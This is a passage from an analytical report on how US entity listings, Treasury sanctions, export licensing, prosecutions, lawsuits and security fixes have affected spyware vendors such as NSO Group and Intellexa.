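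A group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, who had tried and failed to buy NSO in 2023, bought the company in October 2025. The new owners appointed as chairman David Friedman, Donald Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel. Friedman targeted the blacklisting on his first day, as Kahana reported in *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (2025). NSO had already spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to Panagiotopoulos's *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (2026). It had failed to get meetings with President Biden's national security adviser and, in 2025, with officials of Trump's National Security Council.

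NSO was still on the list in the spring of 2026. In May, Rep. Summer Lee wrote to the Commerce secretary about the American purchase and asked whether federal police might use Pegasus (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*, 2026). In July, in an older dispute, a court rejected an appeal by NSO's parent, Q Cyber Technologies, and found that the scheme for acquiring NSO had been artificial and meant to avoid tax (NEWSru.co.il, *Суд признал схему покупки NSO искусственной сделкой для уклонения от уплаты налога*, 2026).

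### How much of the decline the listing caused

NSO was in financial trouble before the listing. It had negative cash flow and falling profits in 2020, and in June 2021 it had $29 million in free cash after drawing all of its $30 million credit line. In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation into spying by NSO's customers. The manager from Berkeley Research Group told London's High Court that NSO had booked no new Pegasus customers since that month, according to The Wire, which cited the Financial Times. An NSO spokesperson disputed this and said demand was strong. If the manager was right, NSO stopped gaining new Pegasus customers four months before the listing.

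Amazon's cloud division, the best-known supplier NSO lost, closed NSO's accounts in July 2021, before the listing and just after Amnesty International had named the division as a host for Pegasus, according to Verdict. After the listing, Dell said it was assessing the effect on its business, and Microsoft welcomed the rule. There is little public evidence that NSO then ran short of anything it needed. It rents many of its servers under false names or through anonymous payments, so it could probably have replaced some suppliers unnoticed. Pegasus was still in use in 2026, more than four years after the listing, when an operator hacked the phone of the rector of Belgrade's university.

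Three other events in the month of the listing could also have lowered the loan's price: Apple sued NSO, Moody's cut NSO's rating, and the Israeli government reportedly shrank the list of countries its cyber firms could sell to. An interrupted time series cannot separate the effects of four events in one month, so the 20-cent drop is closer to an upper limit on the listing's immediate effect than to an estimate of it.

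The listing's slower effects are more plausible. Newspaper scandals fade, but for the next four years anyone who considered buying or financing NSO had to take the blacklisting into account. NSO's spending on lobbyists suggests that it cared a great deal about the listing, although some of that spending came before the listing and part of the aim was to win American customers. Berkeley Research Group also used the blacklisting to argue for blocking sales to repressive governments, which probably prevented some surveillance for some months in late 2021 and early 2022.

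But the pressure also changed which customers remained. According to Berkeley Research Group's lawyers, the only new potential bookings for Pegasus after the scandal came from "elevated risk" customers. Respectable governments apparently backed away first, so a company with half its old revenue may still do well over half as much harm as before. Nobody has measured this, or how many of NSO's lost customers went to its competitors.

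By NSO's own account, the lawsuits threatened it more. In November 2025 it asked a court to suspend an order barring it from targeting WhatsApp, calling the threat "irreparable, potentially existential" (Starks, *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*, 2025). A company asking for such a suspension has to plead irreparable harm, so NSO's lawyers would have used strong words in any case.

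### Other listed firms

Candiru went on the list on the same day as NSO, but it had no billion-dollar buyout behind it and had attracted much less publicity, so its case comes closer to showing what a listing does alone. The company had changed its legal name several times before 2021, most recently to Saito Tech, and the American entry covered its earlier names too. *Mythical Beasts*, the Atlantic Council's second survey of the spyware market, reports that the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru in early 2025 (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025). So three years on the list did not put Candiru out of business or deter American investment. Its accounts are private, however, so it may have lost customers without outsiders knowing.

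In February 2024 the Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment that lets telecoms operators inspect and filter internet traffic, saying that Egypt had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. Sandvine changed its leadership and said it would leave 56 countries that it judged undemocratic. By September it had left 32 of them, and in October the department took it off the list.

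A listing is meant to produce that outcome, and Sandvine's business explains much of why this one did. Most of what Sandvine sold was ordinary network management for operators in countries it could keep serving, and its equipment depended on American parts. Giving up its worst customers cost it some revenue but saved the rest. A spyware vendor can sell only to governments, and NSO's court papers suggest that for a time the risky ones were the only new buyers it could find. The governments Sandvine left could still buy similar equipment elsewhere, and their use of it is unknown.

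Listing Chinese surveillance firms had a third kind of outcome. In October 2019 the department listed 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021, and SenseTime sold shares to the public in Hong Kong at the end of 2021. These firms had large customers at home, led by the Chinese state, and could replace many American components. They might have grown faster without the listing, but there is no sign that Chinese police lost access to face recognition, which several domestic firms could supply by then.

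A listing seems to work best on a firm that needs American supplies and has enough legitimate business to protect. Most spyware vendors have too little legitimate business, and the Chinese firms increasingly did not need American supplies.

### Licences from the exporting state

The government of the country where a vendor is based can forbid the sale itself, which the United States cannot do. Israeli firms need a licence from the defence ministry to sell spyware abroad, and NSO often pointed to those licences when critics raised its customers' abuses. In November 2021 Israeli newspapers reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries open to cyber exporters from 102 to 37, nearly all of them democracies, and that the countries dropped included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico.

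This may have mattered more to NSO than losing American servers. Saudi Arabia had reportedly paid it $55 million and Mexico $61 million, each over several years, while one European customer paid $7 million in 2019. Losing buyers like Saudi Arabia and Mexico would partly explain why NSO's revenue roughly halved.

Israel's government has also used the licences for its own purposes. According to Just Security, it often treats Pegasus as diplomatic leverage, and The New York Times reported in 2022 that India had bought the spyware as a centrepiece of a $2 billion defence deal. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now, quoted by Panagiotopoulos, says Israel has approved sales to governments including Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Azerbaijan, Rwanda and Serbia. A licensing ministry that closes a market overnight can reopen it just as quickly at a friendly government's request.

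Most other exporting states work from the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, on which weapons and sensitive technologies should need an export licence. Israel is not a member but follows the lists. In December 2013 the members added controls on "intrusion software". These cover the systems that create, deliver and command the code on a victim's phone, which are what a government customer buys, but not the code itself.

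Security researchers objected that the wording could also cover the tools they use to find and report flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. The European Union began applying the rule at the end of 2014, but the United States did not do so until October 2021, a few weeks before it listed NSO. The agreement requires members to consider a licence, but each member decides whether to grant it.

The clearest enforcement case involves FinFisher, a Munich company that sold spyware called FinSpy. In 2017 researchers found a sample of FinSpy on a website posing as a Turkish opposition site. Germany had not licensed any sale of it to Turkey. Four civil society groups filed a criminal complaint in 2019, customs investigators searched the company's offices in 2020, and prosecutors then moved to seize its money. The company filed for insolvency in early 2022 and closed. In 2023 prosecutors charged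 four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, under a contract worth about €5 million.

German prosecutors shut down FinFisher, which the American listing has not done to NSO or Candiru. They could do so because FinFisher's offices, bank accounts and managers were within their reach, and because someone had found its software in the wild and recognised it. The shutdown still took about five years from that discovery. It is unknown where FinFisher's customers went afterwards, but by then NSO, Candiru and others were selling comparable products.

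### Resellers, brokers and new investors

Export licences apply to a named buyer and blacklists to a named firm, so intermediaries weaken both. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has mapped these intermediaries in three studies. Its 2024 map of 435 entities showed how often vendors changed their names and moved between jurisdictions. The second study, by Graham and colleagues, raised the count to 561 entities in 46 countries. The third, the 2026 brief *Mythical Beasts*, is based partly on anonymous interviews with people in the trade.

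The third study distinguishes two kinds of intermediary, brokers and resellers. Brokers mostly buy single exploits from researchers and sell them on, sometimes through a chain of other brokers. Resellers take a finished product, repackage it with training and support, and sell it under their own contract. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, set up its own reseller in 2017 to promote its spyware outside Israel and get around European export rules. In 2018 Bangladesh, which bans trade with Israel, bought Israeli surveillance equipment through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. Ten resellers served the Mexican market alone, some with contracts that concealed what the product was and that NSO had made it.

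Resellers may also weaken the effect of the Entity List. The documents that showed American hardware inside a Pegasus system came from a contract between an NSO reseller and the government of Ghana. If a reseller buys the servers and delivers them straight to the customer, NSO may never take possession of them, and an American manufacturer may not know its product is going into a Pegasus installation.

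People in the trade told the Atlantic Council that each broker adds 10 to 15 percent to the price of an exploit, so a chain of three raises it by between a third and a half. The firm that sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption agency added nearly $1.5 million. The Atlantic Council concluded that markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states and agencies. This is about the only evidence that the controls raise buyers' costs as the friction view predicts, but it is anecdotal, and brokers would charge for their services even without the controls.

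The growth in the maps is weak evidence that the market itself grew. Of the 130 entities Graham and colleagues added, only 43 were founded in 2024, and the rest were older firms that the first study had missed. The researchers also counted an existing firm as still active unless they found signs that it had closed. Both choices are reasonable with secretive companies, but the data could show little change even if export controls had driven many vendors out of business.

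People are harder to list than companies. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reports that Shalev Hulio left NSO and swore off spyware but kept working with former NSO colleagues in a network of cybersecurity ventures. The second map has a separate category, "alumni", for companies that share staff or investors with a spyware firm but don't sell the same thing.

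Investment is the largest gap in the American rules. The second map counted 31 American investors in spyware companies, up from 11, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample. They include AE Industrial Partners, which invested in the Israeli vendor Paragon in late 2024. Nobody has published the sums invested. Graham and colleagues argue that American money is undermining American policy, and they want the government to require disclosure of such investments. An article in Lawfare argues instead that investment gives Washington more control over the industry, since American owners are subject to American law.

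The purchase of NSO will test that argument. So far its American owners have used their position to ask for the company's removal from the Entity List. Panagiotopoulos suggests that moving NSO into an American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the list applies only to foreign firms.

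## Financial sanctions, public exposure and prosecution: the Predator case

The export listing did not bar investors from buying NSO Group, and American investors bought it in 2025. Financial sanctions forbid deals of that kind. The US Treasury first used them against a commercial spyware business in March 2024, when it sanctioned people and companies behind Intellexa, the group that sells Predator. Researchers had been counting Predator's servers since the previous autumn, so their data cover the periods before and after the sanctions. Visible activity collapsed that month and later returned at a lower level. But the sanctions came four days after a report exposed the servers, and the operators then became better at hiding.

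### How a Treasury designation works

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, and can add a foreign person or company without a court ruling if their conduct fits the grounds in an executive order. For Intellexa, it relied on an order about malicious cyber activity. Once a target is listed, any American bank or company that holds its property must freeze and report it. Americans may not pay the target, take its money, invest in it or provide it with services unless the office grants a licence.

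The freeze also covers companies that are not on the list if sanctioned people together own at least half of them. If one sanctioned person owned 30 percent of a new firm and another owned 20 percent, the rule would block the firm from its first day.

The law mainly binds Americans, but in practice it also affects people and banks abroad. A bank in Athens or Dubai usually needs a bank in New York to process a dollar payment, and the New York bank has to stop the payment if a sanctioned party is involved. The office can also sanction foreigners who give a target material support. Banks in many countries therefore check their customers against the list and drop those on it, even when local law would let them stay. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, went on the list in 2025 over an unrelated dispute. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts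 and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. A designation can leave a firm's owner without a credit card, whereas an export listing makes it harder for the firm to buy American software.

Spyware vendors are better placed than most targets to get around financial sanctions because their customers are governments, which can pay in their own currency, through a local intermediary, to a company whose registered owner is not on the sanctions list.

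### The sanctions on Intellexa and the removals of 2025

The Commerce Department put four Intellexa companies on the Entity List in July 2023. On 5 March 2024 the Treasury went further and sanctioned two individuals and five entities (Paganini, 2024, *Predator spyware operation is back with a new infrastructure*). The individuals were Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder and a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, and Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies who helped manage the group. The entities were companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. On 16 September 2024 the Treasury added five more people and a company in the British Virgin Islands, which it said had enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions for the network.

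In February 2024 the State Department also announced that it would refuse visas to people involved in the misuse of commercial spyware. In April it said it was acting against 13 people, whom it did not name. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about cyber threats, says the ban covers people affiliated with Intellexa.

On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi from its sanctions list. It had described Harpaz as a senior Intellexa manager and Gambazzi as the owner of two of the group's companies. The department told Reuters that the three had petitioned for reconsideration, which it called a normal administrative process, and that each had shown steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. It did not publish the evidence.

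The Treasury says the purpose of sanctions is to change behaviour, so a target who changes can ask to be removed from the list. If the three really left, the removals are a small success, because Intellexa lost a manager, an owner and the person who understood its offshore companies. But people in the spyware trade often keep working together under new company names, and from outside a real departure looks much like a transfer of shares to a friend. Dilian and the companies stayed on the list.

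### How Recorded Future finds Predator's servers

When a target opens a Predator link, the phone contacts a delivery server, which sends the exploit. Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Operators Rebuild Multi-Tier Infrastructure to Target Mobile Devices* (2024) explains how the company finds these servers. The company started with technical traces that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published in September 2023 after attacks on the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy. It then looked for other servers with the same unusual configuration. For example, a Predator delivery server completes an encrypted connection only if the visitor requests the correct domain name.

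The domain names were a further clue. Nearly a quarter imitated news sites, and one copied the name of the Botswana newspaper Mmegi.

Recorded Future used data on traffic between servers to identify Predator's customers. Each delivery server regularly contacted a second server through the same uncommon port, and the second server contacted a fixed internet address inside one country. The company takes that address to be the customer's. In March 2024, it linked Predator to eleven countries this way, including Botswana and the Philippines, where nobody had reported it before.

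These counts of customers equipped to attack don't show how many people they attack, since a customer with one server could infect two phones or fifty. The March 2024 report identified no specific victims.

### The falls and the recoveries

On 2 October 2023 the French security company Sekoia published details of Predator's servers, and the number of active servers fell sharply. CyberScoop reported that this seemed to show that public exposure could disrupt a spyware firm. Within two weeks the operators had begun to rebuild. Recorded Future lists 81 domains from the rebuilt network, all of which appeared between 25 October and 28 December.

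Recorded Future exposed that second network on 1 March 2024, and the operators largely dismantled it. For some months Predator seemed nearly inactive. Then Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024), published on 5 September, described a third network, which had more than doubled in size between 1 June and 1 August. The report grouped the servers into four clusters, three of which appeared active. One belonged to a customer in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was not on the March list. About two weeks after publication, the Congolese operator's activity stopped, and the Angolan operator's stopped at around the same time.

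Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) reported in June that Angola had resumed using Predator early that year and that Mozambique was also a customer. It found fewer current operators than before. In December, *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*, by Recorded Future researcher Vögele (2025), identified Iraq as another customer with medium confidence and reported less infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024. Vögele also checked which customers were still in contact with a group of servers linked to a Czech company, which plays a central but unclear role in the system.

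| Country | First reported by Recorded Future | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, Mongolia | March 2024 | Connected in December 2025 |
| Angola | March 2024 | Silent from about September 2024, back in early 2025, connected in December 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | March 2024 | Apparently inactive in September 2024, connected in December 2025 |
| Botswana | March 2024 | Disconnected in June 2025 |
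| Trinidad and Tobago | March 2024 | Disconnected in May 2025 |
| Egypt | March 2024 | Disconnected in March 2025 |
| Philippines | March 2024 | Unclear |
| Armenia, Indonesia, Oman | March 2024 | No later status reported |
| DR Congo | September 2024 | Stopped in about mid-September 2024 |
| Mozambique | June 2025 | Active until at least late June 2025 |
| Iraq | December 2025 | Probably active in 2025 |

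Of the eleven countries on the first list, only four were clearly still connected at the end of 2025. This number is more useful than Recorded Future's frequent statement that it has found operators in "more than a dozen countries". That figure is a running total, which can only rise, so it doesn't show whether the sanctions worked.

The published domain lists give another rough measure. In the March 2024 list, 77 domains were live on 1 February 2024. In the June 2025 list, 52 were live on 1 March 2025, about a third fewer. A live domain isn't proof of spying. One of the 52 belonged to a cluster that Recorded Future believes was active only from August to November 2024.

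### Whether sanctions or exposure caused the fall

The March 2024 collapse followed both the exposure of 1 March and the sanctions of 5 March, so we can't tell from the timing which caused it. The September case has the same problem, because the Congolese operator stopped about two weeks after the report of 5 September and within a few days of the Treasury's second round of sanctions on the 16th. Recorded Future attributes the silence to its own report, but the government might also have paused because of the new sanctions on its supplier.

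October 2023 is the best available test of exposure alone, because it came with no financial sanctions and the servers still vanished. Once someone has published a server's address, security companies can block it and potential victims can search their messages for it, so the operator has to abandon it with or without sanctions. A sharp drop in servers straight after publication therefore probably means mostly that operators were moving to new ones.

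Sanctions seem to explain the slower changes better. After the October 2023 exposure, the network returned to a stable size in about three months. After March 2024, rebuilding did not speed up until June, and after six months Recorded Future could see three active clusters, though it had recently seen customers in eleven countries. Sanctions could plausibly cause such a delay by making it harder to pay staff and suppliers and by scaring away customers who had alternatives. But the operators had started registering domains for the third network in early January 2024, before either the report or the sanctions, so part of the replacement was routine.

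Recorded Future says the decline was probably due to public exposure, sanctions and other political pressure, and the growing difficulty of finding exploits, especially for iPhones. Its own reports were part of that exposure, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much exposure mattered. Counting a rival vendor's servers over the same months would help separate the effect of sanctions from that of harder-to-find exploits, which should have hurt both vendors, while sanctions hurt only Intellexa.

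Some of the fall is probably detection bias. By September 2024 the operators had added another layer of servers between the delivery servers and the customer, which makes it harder to identify the customer's country. They also replaced domain names that imitated local newspapers with pairs of seemingly random English words. By late 2025 they were putting more servers behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and so conceals where a site is hosted.

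The whole decline in domains could be explained by Recorded Future finding a smaller share of them. If it found 90 percent in early 2024 and 60 percent a year later, the true totals would be about 86 and 87. Its June list missed at least three domains linked to Iraq that were live during the period it covered, which Vögele published in December 2025.

In September 2024, Vögele told The Record that Predator was clearly resurgent, though some activity might always be undetectable. According to his 2025 report, the customers in Botswana, Egypt, and Trinidad and Tobago may have given up Predator, or may only have moved their servers. The Saudi case supports the second possibility, since the Saudi cluster looked like leftovers in 2024 but the customer was connected a year later.

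A customer that drops Predator may keep spying with another company's product. Kazakhstan had earlier used products from NSO, FinFisher and the Italian firm RCS Lab, so it would know where to look for a replacement. Nobody has counted how many of Intellexa's lost customers switched.

The sanctions and the exposures together probably reduced the number of Predator customers for at least a year. A lasting fall of a third in the network would be a better result than most booter takedowns achieved, but the counts are also consistent with a much smaller fall. They don't show how much of the fall the Treasury's sanctions caused.

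### Front companies

The Treasury's sanctions list covers the people and companies it names and any companies they own, but Intellexa had long operated through other people's names and companies. Greek police found that Intellexa had paid nearly €3 million to Dvir Horef Hazan, a Czech bistro owner and programmer, and to three of his companies. A Czech investigation found that the registered director of Cytrox, the firm that first developed Predator, was a pensioner who had not heard of Intellexa.

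Vögele used customs records to trace another firm, Pulse FZCO in Dubai. In October 2023, three months after the export listing, Pulse sent goods worth about $12.4 million to a Kazakh importer. It also shipped equipment to Botswana's intelligence service that month, and Predator activity linked to Botswana began about a month later.

The websites of Pulse and three related companies became active between 8 and 26 March 2024, starting three days after the first sanctions. This looks like a response to the sanctions, though Pulse at least was already trading. The Treasury named none of the four in 2024, so a bank that checked only the official list would not have found them.

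Vögele argues that to evade sanctions, vendors turn to personal devices, informal suppliers and scattered companies, all of which are harder to secure. That should raise prices and cause mistakes, and it may have made leaks more likely. It also puts people who have already been spied on at risk, because a vendor with poor security may lose their data to somebody else.

### The Intellexa leaks and Google's warnings

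In December 2025 Amnesty International and several news organisations published the Intellexa Leaks, a set of internal documents and training videos. They are the best source on how Intellexa worked, including its staff's remote access to a customer's live system. Much of the material predates the sanctions, so it is weaker evidence of what changed afterwards.

The leaks and related documents also describe Aladdin, a system for infecting phones through online advertising. When someone opens a web page, companies bid in an instant auction to show that person an advert. Intellexa planned to recognise the target, win the auction and show an advert that delivered the exploit. A 2022 demonstration used fake job offers aimed at graphic designers and activists. Vögele knew of no report that anyone had used Aladdin on a real target. The same week, however, Google's analysts reported that Intellexa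 had used malicious adverts and had created companies to enter the advertising business, and that advertising platforms had then closed those companies' accounts.

Also in December, Google warned the holders of several hundred accounts that Intellexa's customers had targeted them. The warnings went to people in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. They covered everyone Google had identified as a target of those customers since 2023, so some of the attacks must have predated the sanctions, and the total can't show whether attacks were becoming rarer. Uzbekistan and Tajikistan do not appear in Recorded Future's lists. Its researchers may have missed customers there, or a foreign government may have targeted people in those countries, as a Vietnamese operator targeted members of the European Parliament.

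Individual cases have more precise dates. Amnesty found that in May 2024, two months after the first sanctions and during the apparent lull, Predator infected the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from the Pakistani province of Balochistan received a Predator link on WhatsApp. Recorded Future separately found signs of Predator aimed at people connected to Balochistan. These cases show that the sanctions did not stop Predator, but two known targets are too few to estimate how many there were.

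### The Greek convictions

The Greek affair began in 2022, after the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party, said they had been targets. The intelligence chief and the prime minister's top aide resigned over it, but the government has always denied buying Predator. The data protection authority later found that 87 people had received messages carrying Predator links. The national intelligence service had been using conventional wiretaps on 27 of them, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

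On 26 February 2026 a court in Athens convicted four people connected with Intellexa of hacking, misusing personal data and violating the privacy of communications. They were Dilian, Hamou, the businessman Felix Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company Krikel supplied the Greek police. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The four face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. The appeal had not taken place by the start of December 2026, according to Dnews' *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών* (2026).

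The court did not establish who ordered the spying. In November 2026 the prosecutor of Greece's Supreme Court again shelved the wider wiretapping case and declined to open a new inquiry, according to Μουστάκα's *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών* ("The wiretapping case is shelved again") (2026). *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (Dnews, 2026) reports that Koukakis has taken his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights.

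In July 2026, eight other people who say they were victims sued Intellexa and individuals linked to it for about €1 million each for moral harm (The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026)). A court is due to hear the case, for €7.6 million in total, in April 2027 (Ντάφλος's *Predator* (2026)).

### Whether a conviction differs from a sanction

Sanctions and prosecution both fall on individuals, and the Treasury had already sanctioned three of the four people whom the Athens court convicted. Leaving the company can get someone off the sanctions list, but it doesn't remove the risk of prison. The Treasury delisted Hamou in December 2025 because she had distanced herself from Intellexa, and eight weeks later the court convicted her for what had happened while she was there. Sanctions therefore give an executive a reason to leave once the Treasury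 has named them, while the prospect of prison gives a manager or engineer a reason not to join.

A conviction also requires proof, and spyware vendors' business depends on denying responsibility. Under leaked Intellexa contracts, customers were to provide and manage their own servers and domains, but Recorded Future found signs that the company was more involved. For example, domains for customers in different countries were bought on the same day from the same registrar. The more a vendor runs the attacks itself, the less plausibly it can claim that it only sold a product, and the more easily prosecutors can charge its managers with the hacking.

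Prosecution reaches far fewer cases, however. Greek prosecutors had victims in Greece, an Intellexa office in Athens and newspapers that kept reporting on the case, yet Koukakis waited almost five years for a ruling. In Angola or Kazakhstan, prosecutors work for the government that probably bought the spyware. Even without that obstacle, other European victims have done worse than Koukakis. Rijtano interviewed targets in Spain, Hungary, Poland and Italy, and none had seen anyone convicted. Authorities in Spain and Hungary refused to give targets basic information, citing national security.

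A vendor can also respond by moving. Vögele sees the industry splitting, with some sanctioned firms seeking respectability through takeovers and others moving to places with less oversight. If so, a European conviction may protect Europeans from vendors based in Europe but do little for an Angolan journalist whose government buys from a firm in the Gulf.

It is too early to measure any of this. The detailed server counts stop in December 2025, before the verdict, and an appeal court could still overturn the verdict. Managers who live or travel in Europe are the most likely to take notice, because Greece can jail only people it can take into custody. A government that ordered the spying has had less to fear so far, because the only people convicted in Greece were involved in selling the spyware.

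## Lawsuits and security fixes by phone and messaging companies

Greek prosecutors could act against Intellexa because it had victims and an office in Greece. A phone or messaging company can act against a vendor almost anywhere, because the attack runs through the company's own product. It can sue the vendor or fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Neither requires a government agency to act, though a lawsuit still has to go through the courts, where WhatsApp's case against NSO Group is now in its eighth year.

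### WhatsApp v. NSO, 2019 to 2025

In the spring of 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 phones. Its engineers had reverse-engineered the app and built a modified version that sent the attack through WhatsApp's servers. WhatsApp and its owner sued NSO that October, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the primary US law against hacking.

NSO first argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out that every spyware vendor sells to governments, so the argument could have protected the whole industry from American lawsuits. An appeals court rejected the argument, holding that the American statute on foreign states' immunity rules out immunity for private companies. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Davis Polk's *Landmark summary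 judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, an account by WhatsApp's lawyers.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court in Oakland, ruled that NSO was liable. EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* explains that NSO exceeded its authorised access and broke WhatsApp's terms of service by sending its code through WhatsApp's servers in California. She also penalised NSO for withholding evidence. According to Amnesty International's *Global* (2025), the case papers showed that NSO itself, not the government customer, "installs and extracts" the data from a target's phone.

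In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, the full amount the company had asked for, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the compensation. Precedent allowed a higher ratio only for "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to put NSO's conduct in that category. The final judgment came to $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO was spending about $10 million a month at the time, so the judgment equaled less than two weeks of its spending.

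### What the injunction forbids and leaves open

The court order against future attacks could cost NSO far more. Under the final text of 12 November 2025, NSO needs WhatsApp's written permission to develop, use or sell any technology that interacts with or imitates WhatsApp. It may not open accounts on the service, collect data from it or reverse-engineer its code. It must also delete the code it built to work with WhatsApp and the data it took.

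NSO's customers want to read encrypted chats, and its lawyers acknowledged that Pegasus had never stopped collecting WhatsApp messages. They argued that this was lawful because NSO no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install the spyware. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025), Judge Hamilton disagreed, reasoning that privacy is part of what WhatsApp sells, so secretly reading its users' messages harms the company as well as the users.

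The order still has large gaps. It excludes NSO's foreign government customers, who were not parties to the case. It covers only WhatsApp, because the evidence concerned nothing else. It therefore does not stop NSO from attacking people through Apple's or Google's products, or even through Meta's Instagram. It does not bind rival vendors. The judge also struck out a clause that would have required NSO to certify its compliance.

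The exclusion of governments may matter less than it seems. If NSO installs the spyware, a customer can infect someone through WhatsApp only if NSO breaks the order.

NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal but gave NSO up to 45 days to ask the higher court to do so, according to Smalley, in *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*. NSO had argued that the injunction would stop the American government from using its products, CyberScoop reported. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by ten other civil society groups, argues that NSO is itself a threat to American security and that any benefit to Washington is unreliable. Outside groups were still filing briefs on 20 May 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*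 (2026), and there was no sign of a ruling by early December.

### Why Apple dropped its case

Apple sued NSO in November 2021 and dropped the suit in September 2024, saying that continuing risked exposing "vital security information". To prove an attack, a phone maker has to show how it detected the attack, and the defendant's side normally gets to see that evidence. NSO could have learned which traces its Pegasus spyware leaves and removed them. Pixel Envy's blog post *NSO Group Banned From Using or Supplying WhatsApp Exploits* called Apple's decision mystifying, given Meta's later win against NSO.

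WhatsApp faced the same problem as Apple when it tried to enforce its court victory. On 8 June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt and impose escalating fines. WhatsApp said it had disrupted new attempts to make users click on malicious links to outside websites (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). The attempts targeted fewer than ten people, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon (Jungco, *Meta*, 2026). Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, also attributed 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO, saying their registration patterns, devices and connections to known NSO servers resembled those of earlier NSO testing.

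WhatsApp would not disclose the details behind that attribution because it feared helping spyware companies avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, a finding that requires "clear and convincing evidence". She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail, according to Smalley (2026) in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction, as Rijo (2026) emphasises in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*.

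A year earlier, the same judge had agreed with WhatsApp that NSO's secrecy unfairly left WhatsApp to work out how NSO was collecting messages. The contempt ruling put much the same burden back on WhatsApp.

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". That may be too strong, since WhatsApp won the main case. But that case concerned a flaw WhatsApp had fixed in 2019, so the details were probably much less useful to attackers by then, whereas enforcing the injunction meant revealing methods WhatsApp still uses. The judge's position was also reasonable, because without the details the court would have had to fine NSO on the word of one Meta employee, with no way to check whether he was right. An independent expert could perhaps examine the methods in confidence, though NSO would object that it could not answer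 evidence it had not seen.

### How a fix destroys what the vendor has bought

A security fix works without anyone having to prove who was responsible for an attack. It disables the exploit on every updated phone, regardless of who sold the exploit or where the customer is, and the vendor has to find or buy a replacement. WhatsApp's lawyers counted three methods that NSO had used to install Pegasus through the service. Each time one stopped working, NSO switched to another, and it continued even after WhatsApp sued. In some cases WhatsApp had not detected the attack and broke it by accident when it changed its software. NSO's head of research answered "this is our business" when lawyers asked whether the firm still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security.

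Hardening means redesigning a product so that an attacker needs more than one flaw to break in. A browser, for example, opens web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the system. An attacker who takes over the browser needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox, and often a third to control the phone. A vendor selling such an attack has to obtain every flaw it uses, and the attack fails if the phone maker fixes any one of them.

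Apple's Lockdown Mode and Android's Advanced Protection Mode go further by restricting features that attackers tend to abuse, which makes phones somewhat less convenient to use. Charrier and colleagues recommend both to people at risk, along with restarting the phone regularly. These modes protect only people who switch them on, and people who don't know a government is interested in them have little reason to do so.

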